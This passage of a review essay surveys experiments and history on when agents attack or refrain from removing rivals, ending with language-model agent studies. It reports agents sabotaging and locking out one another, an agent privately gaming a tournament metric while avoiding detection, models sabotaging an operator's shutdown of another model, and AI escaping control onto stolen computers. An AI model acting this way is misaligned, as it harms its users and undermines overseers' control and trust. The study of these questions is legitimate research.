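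The design kept students from building trust or punishing an attack, because each pair chose only once and two students who split in the first round had to go on splitting. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) studied a two-stage game in which a rising power made an offer in each stage and a declining power, whose chance of winning fell between the stages, accepted it or fought. As Powell's theory predicts, the declining power fought less often when its chance of winning fell by less and when the rising power could commit itself in advance. Wars were also rarer when the two sides could communicate or met repeatedly.

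### Attacks with nothing to gain

In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) studied attacks that gained the attacker nothing but safety. Two players earned money over many rounds, and in any round either could "deactivate" the other. The victim lost everything earned so far, earned much less from then on and could not strike back. Abbink and de Haan found that players did not attack out of nastiness alone, but strongly feared that others would. According to Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, that fear drove as many as 80% of players to strike.

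Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi ran a simpler version in 2013. Students in Japan each received 1,500 yen and sat at a computer with a button. If neither student in a pair pressed it within a minute, both kept the full amount. Pressing it cost the attacker 100 yen and the other student 1,000 yen, and it disabled the other student's button. About half of the students pressed it. When only one student in each pair had a working button, just one of 26 pressed it.

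Their fear was partly self-fulfilling. If each student is equally likely to be faster, a student whose partner presses ends up with 950 yen on average by pressing and 500 by waiting. Pressing costs 100 yen if the partner waits, so it is worthwhile when the partner is more than about 18% likely to press. Half of the students pressed, so a student who guessed this correctly would have made more money on average by attacking.

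In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017) repeated the experiment with 176 students, who each started with 1,000 yen and could lose 500 to an attack. By the same arithmetic, attacking was now worthwhile only if the partner had more than a one-in-three chance of attacking. Only 19% of the students attacked, so restraint earned more on average. This fits the model by Chassang and Padro i Miquel, in which people have more reason to strike first when being attacked is worse. Afterwards, 157 of the 176 students, including half of the 34 attackers, said that mutual restraint would satisfy them more than a successful attack.

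However, comparing separate experiments is risky, and another experiment fits the pattern less well. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016), each student had 500 yen and could lose 400. Attacking made financial sense only if the other side was at least 40% likely to attack, yet about 40% of individuals facing another individual attacked. Groups of three facing one person attacked about twice as often, although they might seem to have had the least to fear. One possible reason is that a lone attacker could cost the whole group 1,200 yen.

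Spite may also matter more than the 2013 result suggested. In *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, 57% of participants attacked when both sides could, but 32% attacked even when their partner could not. When participants could press a second button to protect themselves, only 13% of those who faced a possible attack still attacked, while 46% chose protection. *War or Peace?* reports that most American, Chinese and Japanese participants also switched from attack to a defensive button. For an AI agent, the defensive option might be a secure backup or the ability to move to another server.

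### Weapons, secrecy and trade

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) added an arms race to the first-strike game. They paired 228 students in Australia for 13 rounds, and each student usually earned between A$1.70 and A$3.40 a round. A student could buy one weapon per round for A$1 and could pay A$1.50 to strike. A strike knocked out only the other player if the attacker had more weapons, both players if they had equal numbers, and only the attacker if the attacker had fewer. Victims lost all their earnings and 90% of their later income. Nobody made money from a strike, so players who cared only about money, and knew that their partners did too, would never have bought a weapon.

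| Condition | Pairs in which somebody struck |
|---|---|
| Equal start, weapons visible | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Equal start, weapons hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One player starts half a weapon ahead, weapons visible | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Same, but the players can also trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

When players started equal and could see each other's weapons, one player got ahead in 17 pairs, and in nine of those pairs the player who got ahead attacked immediately. When weapons were hidden, one player got ahead without knowing it in 16 pairs, and all 16 stayed at peace. This is compatible with the finding that programs cooperate more easily when they can read each other's code, because evidence that a rival intends restraint gives a player a reason to show restraint too, while evidence that the rival is weak is something the player can use to time an attack. An AI agent that published its code might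 reveal both its intentions and its weakness.

Small leads were more dangerous than large ones. Of the 21 strikes in the uneven condition without trade, 15 came when the players were only half a weapon apart. Seven of the nine pairs that stayed at peace kept a gap of at least one and a half weapons. A player who was half a weapon behind could take the lead with one purchase, so the leader had reason to strike at once. A larger gap gave the leader time to wait.

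Trade reduced strikes considerably but did not significantly change spending on weapons. The players bargained over A$7 a round, and most agreed on equal shares. A strike ended the bargaining permanently, and the attacker went back to earning a lower amount alone. The experiment supports the earlier models in which destroying a trading partner also ends the benefits of trade.

The students in this experiment earned an average of A$31.50 for about an hour, and the victims of a strike lost only money. If losing meant death, people would probably have stronger moral objections to attacking, but they would also be more afraid of being attacked. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often states or AI systems would strike. They do show that people may attack with little motive, since many of these students paid to inflict a heavy loss on a stranger who had done nothing to them.

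### Truces in the trenches

Some soldiers in the First World War held back from attacking the enemy, even though this put their own lives at risk. *Hierarchical Incentives and the Evolution of Local Cooperation in Wartime* (Becchetti, Salustri and Solferino, 2026) discusses the "live and let live" truces on the Western Front. Opposing units avoided unnecessary shelling and let each other recover the wounded. In the Christmas Truce of 1914, soldiers met between the trenches to exchange gifts and sing carols.

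In 1984, Robert Axelrod argued that these truces arose because trench warfare kept the same small units opposite each other for long periods. A unit that broke a truce could expect retaliation from the same enemy the next day. This is an ordinary repeated game, but the players were units rather than individual soldiers, so if a sniper killed a man, his comrades could still retaliate. The truces are therefore evidence about players that survive an attack. They would resemble a truce among AI agents only if a deleted agent left copies or allies behind.

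Commanders ended the truces by disciplining soldiers, moving units and changing the rules of engagement. A newly arrived unit had no history of restraint with the enemy opposite. Axelrod attributed the end of the truces mainly to the raids that headquarters ordered, because soldiers could fire shells harmlessly for show but could not fake a raid.

Becchetti and colleagues model the conflict between soldiers and commanders. In the letters used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, with keeping a truce as restraint, they assume that R > T and P > S, so each unit does best by matching the other side. Commanders impose a penalty e on units that keep a truce. Truces spread only if the share of units already keeping them is greater than

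(e + P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

Suppose R is 5, T is 3, P is 1 and S is 0. Without a penalty, truces spread once more than a third of units keep them. A penalty of 1 raises that threshold to two thirds, and with a penalty above 2, even a universal truce is unstable. A small increase in a penalty near 2 can therefore end a truce that seemed stable.

Commanders in the model end the truces if continued fighting is worth more to them than the cost of imposing it. That cost is about 2 if a penalty of e costs them e²/2 and brings no other benefit.

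The assumption that R is greater than T makes restraint easier to explain. It may describe soldiers who gained little by killing men in the opposite trench, but it removes the temptation to delete other agents on a crowded server. The model's account of authority is more useful for AI systems, since an outside authority can enforce aggression as well as restraint. Owners who rewarded agents for disabling rivals would have the same effect as commanders who punished truces.

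### The decline of conquest

Fazal's *State Death* examines two centuries of invasion and occupation. In *The Return of Conquest?*, Fazal (2022) reports that a state disappeared about every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, but that violent state death almost stopped after that. The most vulnerable states were buffer states, which lie between two rivals. Balance-of-power reasoning suggests that each rival should protect a buffer from the other, but each also has a reason to seize it first. A state's own power poorly predicted whether it would survive.

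In 2001, Mark Zacher reported a similar change in wars over territory. About 80% of these wars redistributed territory before the end of the Second World War, compared with about 30% afterwards. He attributed the change to a territorial integrity norm, under which states stopped accepting borders redrawn by force.

That norm may be narrower than its name suggests. In 2020 the political scientist Dan Altman argued in *Evolution of territorial conquest after 1945* that attempts to conquer whole states had become rare, but attempts to take parts of them remained much more common than earlier studies had recognised. Governments increasingly seized small areas and tried to avoid a war over them. Similarly, a norm might stop AI agents from deleting each other but not from taking each other's processor time.

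State death is also less final than deleting an AI system without a backup, because the people of a conquered state usually survive and can rebuild it, sometimes with help from other states. Poland disappeared in 1795 and returned in 1918, and Iraq's annexation of Kuwait in 1990 lasted about seven months.

### Could the long peace be luck?

The years since 1945 have also had fewer very large wars, a pattern that historians call the long peace. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) asked whether this could be chance. He studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and counted the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or about one every six years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or about one every 13 years.

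Clauset simulated alternative histories by keeping each war's start date and drawing its size at random from the historical record. The underlying risk never changed in these simulations, yet 62% contained a period at least as long and as free of large wars as the long peace. If large wars continued at the slower postwar rate, the long peace would have to last about another century after 2003 to be distinguishable from chance by the usual statistical standard. With no large wars after 2003, it would take only a few decades less. The same model gives a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred years.

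The frequency or severity of war may still have changed. Clauset notes that the small number of wars makes any change hard to detect, and that more frequent conflict in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia may have offset a real change in Europe. Studies using other statistical methods do find changes. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) identify changes around 1910 and 1950, and also in the 1830s and 1994. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds some evidence of a decline from 1947 onwards.

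All three studies measure battle deaths, whereas a non-destruction norm concerns whether states survive. States could stop abolishing each other and still kill as many soldiers as before. If states had kept disappearing at the old rate of one every three years, about 25 would have disappeared between 1945 and 2022. Chance is a weaker explanation for the decline in state deaths than for any decline in battle deaths, even though earlier state deaths came in clusters, as when Italy and Germany unified.

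### Why states stopped conquering each other

Nuclear deterrence is the simplest explanation for peace between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had more than 60,000 warheads between them in 1986. It explains much less about why many states with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally survived. Deterrence was also less reliable than the absence of war suggests. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system showed five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. Abbink and colleagues note that he later described his decision as a guess.

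Trade has not consistently gone with peace either. The European powers traded heavily before 1914 and still went to war, while the two Cold War blocs traded little and avoided fighting each other directly. Trade may have reduced the risk of war in both periods, but other causes must have mattered more.

A norm could protect states that have neither powerful weapons nor valuable trade. *Might Unmakes Right* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2025) traces the rule against aggressive war and conquest to the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, which the United Nations Charter later reinforced. But declaring the rule was not enough, since Japan, Italy and Germany all conquered other countries in the decade or so after the pact. A book by Lemke, reviewed by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), covers both sovereign states and groups that controlled territory without being recognised as states. The norm after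 1945 appears to have reduced the death rate of these unrecognised groups more than that of sovereign states. This is surprising if the protection came from legal recognition, although the reviewer considers the book's findings more consistent with a rule-based society of states than with power politics.

Fazal argues that the United States imposed the norm against conquest on other states. On this account, states refrained from conquest partly because a dominant power would punish it, as when an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. The United States is a member of the group, not an outside enforcer. Still, a norm would not sustain itself among equals if it needed one member to be much stronger than the rest and willing to fight for it.

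These explanations are hard to separate because nuclear weapons, American dominance and the United Nations all arrived at about the same time. Recent events may help separate them. In 2022, Russia invaded Ukraine and tried to take the entire state. Fazal's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls this attempt an outlier, but warns that others may be tempted to follow if Russia keeps Ukrainian territory, especially if other states recognise the transfer. Ukraine has survived with military and economic support from the United States and others, but the American commitment has become less certain. After returning to office in 2025, President Trump suggested that Ukraine should give up territory to end the war, and talked about annexing Canada and Greenland.

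In 2026 Becchetti and colleagues still used Ukraine as an example of a war that leaders have reasons to prolong. The norm could outlast American support if it rests mainly on what states expect of each other, but if it rests mainly on American power, more governments should attempt conquest as that support weakens. Attempts to conquer whole states had become so rare that a few years are too short to show which explanation is right.

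## Programs that learn or evolve where rivals can be removed

Researchers can rerun a simulated world many times and change one condition at a time. They can't do this with history, for example by rerunning the twentieth century without nuclear weapons. Many of these simulated worlds use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that bring reward. The designers don't tell the program whether to attack, but they decide what an attack can gain, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

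### Fighting over apples

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of programs in a game called Gathering. The players move around a grid and earn a point for each apple they collect, and the apples grow back after a fixed time. Each player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a set number of steps. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself until the other player returns.

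After 40 million steps of training, players fired more often when apples grew back slowly and when removed players stayed out longer. When apples grew back faster than one player could collect them, a rival did not reduce a player's harvest, and even patient players did not learn to attack.

Longer removals led to more attacks because they give the attacker more time alone, while the harm falls on the victim. If being alone brings a player an extra 0.1 points a step, then with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, removing the rival for 25 steps is worth about 2.2 points, and removing it for 100 steps is worth 6.3. For a less patient player, with a discount factor of 0.9, the values are only 0.9 and 1. More patient players fired more in the experiment, which matches the two-agent server game.

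Agents can also show restraint because they lack the skill to attack. Players with larger neural networks fired more, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to hitting a moving rival being harder to learn than collecting apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two hunters earned more by catching prey together. Larger networks cooperated more in that game because coordination was the harder skill. An AI agent that leaves its neighbours alone might therefore start attacking them after an upgrade, if it had held back only because it didn't know how to attack.

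Attacking rivals can help conserve a resource. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) describes twelve players harvesting apples that stop growing back if too few remain nearby. Only one player could remove others. It learned to guard a small territory, and because it attacked rivals, it could leave enough apples there to regrow. It earned more than the other players, who generally overharvested.

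Researchers still use Gathering. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), language models write the programs that control the players, and a removal lasts 25 steps. Removed players always come back, so players can disable their rivals but can't destroy them.

### Territory

Melting Pot, a collection of test worlds from the AI company DeepMind, includes several "Territory" games in which players can be permanently removed. Players claim walls by painting them, and each claimed wall earns its owner about 0.01 points a step. According to *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a player that takes two hits is out for good, and its walls become unclaimed. Two hits also destroy a wall permanently, so fighting can destroy the walls the players are competing for.

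"For good" means until the end of the episode, which lasts 1,000 steps in the first version. The same program then plays again and can learn from its own removal. A deleted AI agent could not learn from its deletion, although its owner might train a replacement on what happened.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) reports scores for players trained with three learning algorithms, A3C, OPRE and V-MPO. In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms and can avoid conflict by staying in them. The table gives the average points per trained player, excluding the aggressors.

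| Training | Among their own kind | Eight of them with one aggressor | One of them with eight aggressors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 236 | 186 | 27 |
| OPRE | 220 | 158 | 6 |
| V-MPO | 54 | 128 | 6 |
| V-MPO, with shared reward | 233 | 162 | 4 |

The A3C players probably left each other alone most of the time. A wall that gives reward for 900 of the 1,000 steps earns about 9 points, so nine players averaging 236 points must together have kept the equivalent of about 236 walls intact throughout. They also averaged 230 in a test that filled every room with copies of one player, which would expose an aggressive one. But scores don't show how many players survived, because the average would hardly change if one player removed a neighbour and took over its walls.

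V-MPO players averaged only 54 in the same world. They averaged 233 when they shared their rewards equally, so they could hold plenty of walls. Fighting is the most likely reason they didn't when each played for itself. They even did better when an aggressor replaced one of them, which is hard to explain if they were at peace. Sharing rewards did not always help. It lowered the average to 199 for A3C players and to 112 for OPRE players. Each algorithm had only one training run in this world, so the gap between A3C and V-MPO may be partly luck. Even so, the same payoffs led to both a profitable peace and a much worse outcome, as one would expect in a game with several equilibria.

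The aggressors were not rewarded for attacking, but learned to attack by training alongside players that were. A single aggressor lowered the average score of its eight A3C neighbours by about a fifth. A lone A3C player among eight aggressors earned 27 points, while a program trained specifically for that situation earned 273, more than the A3C players earned in peaceful games. The best plan in that situation is often to wait until the aggressors have removed one another and then claim the empty rooms, much as the weakest player in a truel holds its fire.

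Players that stay at home only because their neighbours shoot back can look exactly like players that follow a norm. A harmless neighbour would help tell them apart, because deterrence would not protect it. *Melting Pot 2.0* includes tests with players that do nothing at all. Agapiou and colleagues point out that a program can score well in one of these tests by removing all the idle players at the start and claiming the whole map. A high score in that test is therefore not evidence of restraint.

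Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, found a related problem in a Melting Pot contest that drew 23 teams and included Territory: Rooms. They estimated how well entries did in scenarios that required particular cooperative abilities and in scenarios that required none. The top entries probably owed much of their lead to the latter. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The winner used rules its designers had written by hand for each world.

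In another Melting Pot game, predators earn points only by eating prey, but a predator may eat another predator to remove a competitor. On one map, prey must pass through a narrow gap to escape, and predators that eat each other leave too few to guard it. On that map a rival is worth more alive, as in the models where destroying a trading partner ends the trade.

### Learning whom to punish

A rule against removing others might also last if players learned to punish anyone who broke it. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes players that can see every punishment in the group. Each player learns from these punishments which behaviour the group disapproves of, and has a built-in motive to punish it too. Norms emerged among these players. If a few happen to punish the same behaviour, others can pick up the habit,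 and potential violators learn to avoid that behaviour.

The outcome depends largely on the built-in motive, which is part of every player's design. Selection therefore cannot remove it, whereas in the evolutionary models of enforcement it could. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) notes that other designs simply add a punishing action, rely on reputation systems, or assume a reward for punishing. It tries instead to get agents to learn an effective punishment policy.

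In 2022 Raphael Köster and colleagues trained AI agents to forage where one kind of berry was poisonous but slow to take effect. The agents avoided it better when others punished anyone who ate it. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry improved results further, because it gave the agents more practice at enforcing rules. Agents on the server could likewise enforce minor rules, such as limits on processor time, to stay in practice at punishing deletions, which are rare.

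In many of these worlds, players punish and attack with the same action. In Allelopathic Harvest, a Melting Pot game about planting berries, one hit from a player's beam freezes another player for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit soon afterwards removes the marked player for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score. Players can use the beam to enforce a rule or to get more berries, so researchers can't tell which they are doing from the number of hits. Some enforcement also works by removing agents. In the simulations by Ye and Steinhardt, an agent removed after reports from its peers earns nothing from then on.

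*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) tries to connect such experiments to evolutionary theory. It uses the concept of a correlated equilibrium, in which everyone acts on a shared signal and nobody gains by ignoring it while the others follow it. The walls in Territory: Rooms could be such a signal, as possession is in the Bourgeois strategy, because they mark which area each player should leave alone.

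*NormGym* (2026) places a new agent in a community that already has a hidden rule, which the agent must work out from how others behave and what they punish. The rules are arbitrary, such as the order in which agents may claim seats, so that knowing human customs helps little. The newcomer is much like a fifth agent arriving on the server. But the norm and its enforcement exist from the start, so the test examines how a norm passes to new members and doesn't address how it arises.

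### Programs that evolve in shared memory

In some simulations, programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) describes Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, as one of the first. Short programs copied themselves in a shared memory and competed for processor time, and parasites evolved that ran their neighbours' copying instructions instead of carrying their own.

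Tierra's programs left their neighbours intact because they could not overwrite them, like agents on a server that lack permission to delete anything. The system did the killing, mostly by removing older programs when memory filled up.

Core War, a programming game from 1984, has no such protection. Programs called warriors share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and the last one running wins. Any warrior can overwrite any cell, and one type of instruction stops whatever process runs it. Some warriors scatter this instruction through memory, while others search for an opponent first or make copies of themselves.

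Kumar and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and modify warriors. In each round, their system evolved a new warrior to defeat the champions of earlier rounds. The warriors gradually became better against human-written opponents they had not faced before. Across 96 runs with different starting warriors, the evolved warriors also came to behave slightly more alike, although their code remained as varied. Warriors that ran many processes at once tended to do best, since an opponent has to stop all of them.

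The scoring rewards destruction, so none of these results show that competing programs naturally turn to it. In a battle among N warriors, the rules spread N points evenly over the running time, and at each moment the survivors share them equally. If two warriors both last until the end, each gets 1 point. A warrior that destroys the other halfway through gets 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and one that does so at once gets nearly 2. The total is the same whether they fight or not, so they cannot both gain by sparing each other. Earlier champions also never change, so they cannot learn to reciprocate restraint. Core War under these rules therefore can't show whether restraint would arise if it were rewarded.

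A scoring rule that rewarded restraint would make a better test. Suppose two living warriors shared 5 points over a full battle, while a warrior that was alone throughout got 2. Each warrior would score 2.5 if both survived, and one that destroyed the other halfway through would score 1.25 + 1 = 2.25. If warriors still destroyed each other, that would suggest that restraint is hard to reach even when it scores higher. Both sides would need to keep evolving, as in the shared ecosystems that Kumar and colleagues propose for future work.

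### Malicious software that removes its rivals

Programs also compete for real computers. Some malicious software searches an infected machine for competing malware and removes it, and some then closes the security hole it came through so that others cannot follow. Software that secretly mines cryptocurrency is a common example. If two such programs share a processor equally, either can double its share by removing the other.

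People wrote these programs, so the programs' behaviour reflects what criminals find profitable more than what programs learn. Removing rivals may also be less typical than it seems, because it is more likely to be noticed than leaving them alone.

A rival on the same machine usually offers nothing in return for being spared. It uses processor time, and if it is careless it may alert the owner to both programs. The two may never meet again, so neither can count on being rewarded later for restraint. Reputation helps little, because authors can alter or rename their programs at any time. AI systems that escaped human control and ran on stolen computing power could face much the same problem, since hiding from people would make it hard to keep a recognisable identity.

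Removing malware from one machine rarely destroys it, because its developers have copies elsewhere and can retaliate with a new version. Two groups whose programs kept meeting on the same machines might eventually do better by leaving each other's programs alone, but only if each could recognise the other's programs and neither could easily lock the other out.

Malicious programs coexist when the group behind one profits from another's presence. Some criminal groups use their software to install other groups' programs on machines they have infected, for a fee. Deleting a customer's program would put future payments at risk. These groups also deal with each other repeatedly and have a reputation among buyers to protect, so it is hard to tell how much of their restraint comes from the fee alone.

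## Short experiments with language-model agents

The players in Gathering and Territory begin training without knowing what an attack is. Developers have already trained a language-model agent on a vast amount of human writing, and then on how it should behave, before an experiment starts. The agent can therefore attack or show restraint in the first few minutes, before it has learned anything from the results. Researchers can easily observe which it does, but they find it much harder to tell why.

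### Three agents rewriting one program

The experiment closest to the shared server is Anthropic's "turf war", published in August 2026. Each run had three agents built on the same Claude model. All three were told to rewrite the same program, which ran on a separate machine, but each in a different programming language. At most one could fully succeed, and none knew at the start that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic completed 120 runs with each model.

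Agents of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, repeatedly shut down each other's work and disguised their own programs. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The fourth group was runs that never settled.

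With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The agents that made peace had usually worked out that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Many apologised in writing, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to step in.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a tournament and keep whichever version of the program performed best. One agent, writing in Rust, looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and in its private reasoning reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losers still accepted the result. Unlike an agent that had lost a coin toss for the whole server, they gave up only a task, which made it easier to keep their word. But accepting the result also meant abandoning their users'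 instructions, which makes such agreements less attractive to owners.

A truce did not always mean the agents had shown restraint. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent ended the conflict by force, then reversed its action, and a truce followed. The 98% figure probably includes some of these runs. If one agent locked out the others in 30% of runs but always reversed the lockout, every run could still end in a truce, whereas at most 70% could if it deleted them instead. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly, so their truces may depend more on being able to undo it.

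The agents might have behaved differently if an attack had been permanent. In one run, Mythos Preview considered revoking the other agents' access and called this very aggressive and potentially harmful to real colleagues, so it might have been even more reluctant to delete them. But permanent attacks would also have made waiting more dangerous, which in the model by Chassang and Padro i Miquel can be enough to end a peace. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger, because the agents risked only their tasks.

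All three agents in a run were also copies of one model, which probably made it easier for them to agree. But similar agents don't always cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma run by Anthropic, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. Putting two Mythos 5 agents with one Sonnet 4.6 agent would be a harder test of a norm, because the Mythos agents would have to decide what to do about a neighbour that might keep fighting.

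Short runs also provide little evidence about rare events. If agents could delete each other and the risk of a deletion were 1% per run, 120 runs would still pass without one about 30% of the time. With the same 1% risk per conflict, a group that faced a similar conflict every four hours would more likely than not see a deletion within 12 days.

### Two starving agents

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which language-model agents could kill each other. The agents were placed on a grid based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which agents compete for resources. They spent energy whether they moved or stayed still, and died when it ran out. The agents received no instruction to survive, but they did receive a list of available actions, which included sharing energy with another agent and killing it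 to take its energy.

In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Staying still used one unit per step, so an agent could roughly double its remaining time by killing its neighbour at the start. Masumori and Ikegami also ran a version with one extra sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with an attack when told it was a game |
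|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of the standard trials. In many trials, the two agents searched for food together until both died.

These percentages probably come from only six trials per condition. Masumori and Ikegami do not state the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the reported averages and standard deviations fit six trials. GPT-4o therefore seems to have attacked in five of six trials, and in one of six when told it was a game. If the sentence about a game had no effect, a gap this large would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. The 0% results are also weak evidence, because a model that attacked in a quarter of trials would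 have an 18% chance of making no attacks in six.

The design may also have encouraged attacks, since the form agents filled in at every step had a line for naming a target. Milder wording than "kill" produced similar behaviour in preliminary tests. No one seems to have directly repeated the experiment with newer models, so the attack rates are a poor guide to current agents.

Another of their tests bears on deterrence. Agents had to fetch a treasure they could reach only by crossing poison, which they were told would soon kill them. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which had never attacked a starving neighbour, went for the treasure in every trial. GPT-4o did so in a third of trials. Agents like GPT-4.1 might not need deterring in most situations, but if a task called for deleting a rival, the threat of being deleted in return probably wouldn't stop them.

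### Voting on who should go

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) gave newer models a similar choice to make as a group. Five agents shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needed seven fish a round to survive. In the harshest version, the lake eventually supplied only 28 fish a round, enough for four agents. The agents wrote laws as short computer programs and passed them by majority vote. A law could set catch limits, move savings between agents or permanently remove a member. Rehm tested eight models from four companies, including versions of Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.4.

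The agents often proposed removing someone but rarely agreed to it. Across all versions of the game, about 17% of the 2,171 proposals were laws that would immediately remove a named member, and fewer than 2% of these laws passed. In the harshest version, even the agents that such a law would have spared seldom supported it.

Even with this restraint, only one of 40 runs in the harshest version reached the end without anybody starving. When Rehm let the models reason at length, 11 of 40 runs succeeded, all by removing members. The longer reasoning made the agents more willing to remove a member when that helped the rest survive. When the group instead started with a reserve of 100 fish, removal was mostly unnecessary, and ten of the 11 successful runs kept all five agents.

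Rehm then held one removal law fixed and varied a short note in the voters' instructions. Without a note, agents voted for their own removal 34% of the time when the lake could not feed everyone. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. Telling voters that the removed agent would die reduced support for removing someone else by only 10 percentage points, averaged across all levels of scarcity. Telling them that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning reduced it by 28 points. Agents reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots whichever note they read.

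Timing mattered even more. Only 8% of voters approved a law that would remove a named agent immediately, but 55% approved one that would remove an unnamed agent in a future crisis. Voters generally understood the delayed law, since two-thirds of those who saw the usual one-line summary mentioned the removal when explaining their votes. Agents on the server might similarly refuse to delete a neighbour today but approve a script that deletes the least productive agent whenever memory runs short, which a norm against only direct attacks would not cover.

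Removing an agent is less serious when others can reverse it. In *The Energy Society* (2026), generating text uses up an agent's limited budget, and the agent stops running when the budget is empty. Other agents can reactivate it by donating from their own budgets. When the researchers changed the setting from competitive to cooperative, agents began to make these donations, sometimes deactivating themselves as a result. Models may also protect each other from people. Rehm cites findings that they will sabotage an operator's attempt to shut down another model.

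### Reputation among language-model agents

The agents in these experiments knew little about each other's past behaviour. Donor games test whether a record of it makes agents treat each other better. In Vallinder and Hughes (2024), *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, 12 copies of one model took turns giving resources to each other, and the recipient got two units for every unit given. No pair met twice. A donor could see how generous the recipient had been in its last turn as donor, how generous its partner in that turn had been before that, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds, new agents replaced the poorer half of the group and drew on the survivors' strategies. Each run lasted ten generations.

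Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative in three of five runs. GPT-4o agents became less generous in all five, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed little lasting increase in cooperation. Average donations started at 50% to 54% in the three successful Claude runs, and at 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation needs a minimum level of initial generosity to grow. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but the result fits the theory that both cooperation and defection can be stable.

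Cooperation was weaker when donors could see only the recipient's last action, as models of reputation would predict. Vallinder and Hughes also let donors spend some of their own resources to destroy some of the recipient's. Claude agents used this punishment in 0.06% of encounters and ended up with more resources on average than when it was unavailable. Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and ended up with far fewer.

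These groups might have cooperated because it benefited them or because the model tended to act generously. Zhu, Lin and colleagues designed a donor game that helps distinguish these explanations in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026). They told agents to pursue their own long-term interests and varied whether the game had a known end and whether recipients could post public messages about donors. In theory, self-interested agents should cooperate only if the game has no known end, recipients can post messages, and the agents care enough about the future.

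| Game | Can cooperation pay? | Four reasoning models | Four chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known end, no messages | No | Cooperated 0% of the time | 0% to 36% |
| No known end, with messages | Yes | 69% to 100% | 60% to 99% |
| Known end, with messages | No | Mostly refused | Some cooperated often |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, followed the incentives closely and generally cooperated more as the weight on future rewards rose. Some chat models cooperated even when refusing would have served them better. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused to help, the others gradually stopped helping it.

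The first row of the table is the most worrying for a norm against deletion. Agents learned about a bad donor from the recipient it had let down, and a deleted agent can't post a message. If the reasoning models treated an unreportable deletion like an unreportable refusal, they would have no selfish reason to refrain from deleting. Researchers could test this by letting donors pay to delete a recipient before it posted anything.

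*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which twenty GPT-5-mini agents build industry and armed forces. An agent is eliminated if others seize all its industry. The agents also share an environment that their activity uses up, and everyone loses if it runs out. Agents that could see their neighbours' resources attacked almost three times as often as those that could not. The students in the first-strike experiment by Abbink and colleagues were also more aggressive when they could see each other's weapons.

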